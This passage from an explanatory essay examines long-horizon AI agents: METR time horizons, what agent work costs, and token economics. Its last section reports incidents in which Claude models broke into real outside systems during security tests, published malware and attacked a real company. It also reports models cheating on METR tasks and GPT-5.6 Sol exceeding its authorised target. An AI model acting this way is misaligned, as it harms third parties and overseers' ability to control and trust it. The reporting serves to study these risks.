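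In a different test, however, when a hint in the question changed a model's answer, the penalised models admitted relying on the hint more often than the originals did. An earlier paper found the opposite, mainly because it counted any mention of the hint as an admission. Models that reason more briefly are therefore not necessarily less honest, at least about hints in multiple-choice questions.

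How much planning a model can do without writing it out probably depends on the model. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for suggesting search queries that, under a fixed penalty, went through a phase of answering directly with little visible reasoning. As the penalty continued, its suggestions stopped reflecting what the user had done. Most of the language models in these experiments had between one and nine billion parameters. OpenAI found that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it out, so the same penalty might hide more of a leading model's planning.

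The tasks were also short. A knapsack took three or four moves to fill, and most AppWorld budgets allowed no more than a few dozen turns. On a task that lasts weeks, a bad early decision could waste far more work, so it would be worth spending more compute on planning. But errors in the plan would also have more time to build up.

In every experiment, the researchers chose the goal, whether it was a full knapsack, a high score or a correct answer. Penalizing the agents for thinking changed how they pursued that goal but didn't change the goal. A delivery robot that loses some reward for each planning token may compare fewer routes, but it still earns its reward by delivering the parcel.

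## What long tasks cost deployed agents and how those agents behave

In those experiments, researchers decided how much to penalize an agent for thinking. Once an agent is on sale, its compute costs money, and customers decide whether the work is worth the price. Developers sell agents that can do longer and longer tasks. If customers found planning too expensive, developers would mostly sell cheap systems that handle short tasks. Analysts disagree, however, about how much the longest tasks cost.

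### How long the tasks have become

The best-known figures come from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

1. Skilled professionals attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The average time of their successful attempts is the task's length. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses estimates.
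2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR looks for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length.
4. The length at which the predicted chance is 50 per cent is the agent's time horizon.

An agent with a two-hour horizon might have an 80 per cent chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour one. The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can do, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR leaves out work that people could split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

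According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the longest horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks that long. METR has since warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

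The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. But the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were all wrong by about as much as one person's speed differs from another's. The same proportional increase in human time can also be a bigger step for an AI at some task lengths than at others. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI systems, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

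Cheating makes the measurements even harder. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the measured horizon depended heavily on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

METR has now added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents the new results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. One such task asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Even so, the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the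 bar" within a year.

Barak and Edelman would expect this gap between work that is quick to check and work that is not. But the gap may close as developers find ways to train judgement, and the results so far are consistent with either possibility.

### What an hour of an agent's work costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord asks whether agents complete longer tasks only because developers spend more on each task. He takes the cost of running an agent on a task at the agent's time horizon and divides it by the number of hours the task would take a person. If an agent uses $30 of compute on a task that takes a person two hours, it costs $15 per human hour.

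Ord estimated these costs from a METR chart that shows how each agent's horizon grows with its budget. At first the horizon grows faster than the budget, so the hourly cost falls. Later the horizon levels off, and the hourly cost rises steeply.

| Worker | Hourly cost on shorter tasks | Hourly cost near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 | $120 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |
| Human software engineer | $120 | $120 |

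Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, few customers would pay the price of a long task when agents first become able to do it. He notes that the chart covers few models and that METR's prices for the OpenAI models were only estimates.

His method also has a more serious problem, which is that it estimates the cost of a typical task from a budget large enough for the longest ones. The budget in the chart is the most that an agent may spend on any one task, and part of the horizon's growth comes from successes on tasks much longer than the horizon. Costs calculated from METR's records of individual runs, at public token rates, are far lower. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. Successful runs near the horizon of recent leading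 models cost about 3 per cent as much as a person, and this share had not risen from one model to the next.

These lower figures may be too low for a typical task, because agents tend to succeed on the cheap ones. Customers also pay for failed attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds at a two-hour task half the time and someone spends $15 checking each attempt. At Ord's price for GPT-5, an attempt costs $240, so a success costs

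2 × ($240 + $15) = $510,

more than twice the engineer's $240. If an attempt costs $1.29, a success costs about $33, nearly all of it for checking. This assumes that trying again helps. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The evidence is therefore fairly strong that well-specified software tasks near an agent's horizon are affordable, but much weaker for tasks where checking an answer takes as long as producing it.

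A lower price per token would not settle the question either, because agents use more tokens than they used to. Ord estimates that over seven years the best models grew 4,000 times larger and came to generate about 100,000 times as many tokens per task, while researchers also found very large savings. If the price per token had fallen to 1/1,000 of its starting level, each task would still cost 100 times as much. But if the tasks had grown from ones that take a person three seconds to ones that take three hours, the cost per hour of human work would have fallen to 1/36 of its starting level.

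### When more spending stops helping

METR has also measured how much money an agent can use well. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person below that budget and less above it.

The task was to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already made 33 times faster. METR estimated that a further 1 per cent speedup took a person about 16 hours and cost roughly $2,500. Six models, none of them from the newest generation, could each spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5 per cent. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

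In these runs, a shortage of good ideas limited the agents more than a shortage of compute. The project's maintainer thought about 70 per cent of their ideas were usable, but most were small adjustments to settings. A person with more money to spend kept finding improvements, whereas an agent mostly did not. For these models, the value of computation, measured in dollars, reached zero well before the budget ran out.

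Newer models have probably moved that point. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because it did well on a fixed-budget version of this task. The experiment also tested agents working alone, while most companies have people directing their agents.

### Where the tokens go

An agent can use many tokens in a run without planning much. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models attempt 500 software repair tasks four times each. On average, a task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn conversation about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning problem.

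Most of these were tokens that the models read. An agent works in rounds, and in each round the model writes something, uses a tool such as a file editor and gets the result. The model keeps nothing between rounds except the text, so the software gives it the whole record again every time. Suppose each round adds 2,000 tokens to the record, of which the model writes 500. Over 50 rounds the model writes 25,000 tokens and rereads

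2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 49) = 2.45 million.

Doubling the task to 100 rounds doubles the writing but makes the rereading four times as large.

Providers store the results of processing text that a model has already read, and charge much less when the model reads it again. Bai and colleagues put the price of a written token at roughly 80 times that of a reread one. At that rate, the 25,000 written tokens in the example cost as much as two million reread ones, so rereading still costs more than writing. In their detailed analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, rereading was also the largest cost in every phase of the work.

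| Phase | What the agent does | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Plans, prepares its tools and reproduces the fault | 10% |
| Explore | Searches the code for the cause | 30% |
| Fix | Edits and debugs | 34% |
| Validate | Runs tests | 17% |
| Closeout | Tidies up and summarises | 10% |

The setup phase had the most planning and was the only phase in which the model wrote a relatively large amount. The 10 per cent figure is only a rough guide to how much agents plan, since a model can also compare options while it searches or edits. But long tasks use a lot of compute largely because they are long, and an agent that never planned would still use most of it.

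Planning can even make a task cheaper. Suppose that in the 50-round example, a plan of 2,000 tokens lets the agent finish in 40 rounds. The agent then rereads 890,000 fewer tokens of other text, while writing the plan and rereading it for the rest of the task costs as much as rereading about 240,000 tokens. A charge on tokens would therefore favour this plan.

When a model in the study attempted the same task four times, its success rate rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the second-cheapest, then levelled off. In the more expensive attempts, the agents kept viewing and editing the same files. Some of those attempts were probably expensive because they were going badly, so the comparison doesn't show that a smaller budget would have helped.

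Agents are also poor at predicting how many tokens they will use. When Bai and colleagues asked the models to predict this before starting, the best correlation with actual use was 0.39, and every model guessed too low. An agent that predicts this poorly can't weigh a plan's token use very accurately, even if its developer trains it to.

### Cheap models for easy steps

Customers and developers try to reduce these bills. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that describing the task more carefully substantially reduced token use on some coding tasks. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 matches the performance of Opus 4.8 with 26 per cent fewer steps on average. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on a computer-use test at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. In both cases, the developer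 made the work cheaper or faster without reducing the agent's ability to do long tasks.

Another way to save money is to give easy steps to a smaller model. Suppose a task has 100 steps, a large model costs 50 cents a step and a small one costs two cents. If only ten steps need the large model, the bill falls from $50 to

10 × $0.50 + 90 × $0.02 = $6.80.

This arrangement saves $43.20, so it is worthwhile unless the small model's extra mistakes cost more than that. The difficulty is recognising the ten steps. A delivery robot can easily detect a closed bridge, but a small model may miss a wrong early assumption about a customer's data.

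The blogger Pawel Jozefiak runs an agent on such a mixture. In *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* (2026), he explains that Claude Fable directs the work and smaller models carry it out. He used to pick a small, medium or large model according to the problem's difficulty, but made Fable his default when it came out because he had to correct it less often. One enthusiast's habits can't show what most customers do, but they illustrate how a customer can save money on most steps and still pay for the best available judgement.

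A system that leaves most of its work to small models can still plan ahead. If the large model compares three ways to reorganise a company's records and the small models carry out the best one, the system as a whole has chosen an action for its predicted outcome. Mugan and MacIver's simulated prey similarly followed habit in most places and planned where there were many possible routes. The third step of the claim, that policies using less compute perform nearly as well, can be true for 90 of every 100 actions while the planner still decides the other ten.

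### Long tasks without deep plans

Success at a 12-hour task does not show that an agent planned 12 hours ahead. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. An agent can debug such a system by making a change, running the program and responding to the result.

Agents complete long tasks far more often if they can correct their mistakes. If an agent has a 2 per cent chance at each of 100 steps of making a mistake that would ruin the task, and it corrects none of them, it succeeds only 13 per cent of the time. If it notices and repairs nine in ten, it succeeds 82 per cent of the time without looking any further ahead. Some of what looks like foresight may also be planning that the model learned in training. METR notes that agents take fewer actions than people partly because they can often write working code at the first attempt.

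*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on agents that perform long tasks and sorts the research into six categories: planning, memory, execution control, training, evaluation, and the limits and safety of long-running agents. While an agent works, planning turns the task into steps, memory determines what information the agent has when it decides, and execution control carries out the steps and recovers from failures. The survey also separates the model that chooses actions from its harness, the software that runs tools, stores notes and restarts failed steps. The same model can complete measurably longer tasks in a better harness, and the survey finds that the harness often limits task length.

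A growing time horizon may therefore reflect better notes or better error recovery as much as deeper planning, and nobody has worked out how much each contributes. For example, a harness can give the model a summary of the task and its unfinished steps every few rounds. The agent then pursues the same outcome for days, even if the model could not keep track of it alone. A person can also read and change the aim, because it is written in a file.

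The survey lists common failures in which agents lose track of earlier decisions, declare half-finished work complete and drift away from the goal they were given. These failures also suggest that the agents lack a strong, lasting goal of their own, since a system with one should not need so much help to remember what it is doing. However, an agent could lose track of an assigned goal because it cares little about it.

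### Agents that broke the limits of their tasks

Agents can do harm without a lasting goal. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models ran without the usual safeguards against misuse, as is standard in such tests. Each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

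- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used access from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts, then stopped once it concluded that they were real. When Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it usually carried on.
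- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried to abandon the task and found that it could not.

Anthropic first explained three of these incidents as honest mistakes by models that believed they were in a simulation. After closer study, it withdrew that explanation for Mythos 5. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. Making it clearer that the target was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic describes the model's faults as biased reasoning, because it interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and recklessness, because it kept trying to finish the task even when this could cause harm.

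This conduct fits the behavioural sense of "consequentialist" well. Mythos 5 got past several obstacles on the way to its target, which is the kind of persistence Soares had in mind. It is less clear how far ahead the model planned, because responding to each obstacle as it arose could look the same. The model did foresee some of the harm. It acknowledged possible harm more often when there was clearer evidence that the target was real, but it still carried on. In follow-up questioning, it admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

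However, the models were pursuing the goal in their instructions. Anthropic found no evidence that they pursued anything beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. If a model had kept its access for later use, or had gone on working after it found the text, that would have been evidence of a longer goal horizon. Anthropic was assessing its own products, and a model hiding a lasting goal might have left no sign of it in these runs. METR has begun an independent investigation with access to the transcripts and to Anthropic's staff.

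The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident while testing Mythos 5, which it had deliberately given internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. As in Anthropic's cases, the model was running without the usual safeguards against misuse.

Newer models do these things less often. In Anthropic's simulated version of its Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. It is unclear how well this result carries over to real systems, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. When OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases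 without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

Compute costs did little to prevent any of this. Anthropic could afford to let a single attempt at a routine test run for more than a day, and the models used that time to find ways around whatever blocked them. A five-hour limit would have cut all seven runs short, though not necessarily before a break-in. It would also have stopped a slow agent from finishing a long task that its user wanted done.
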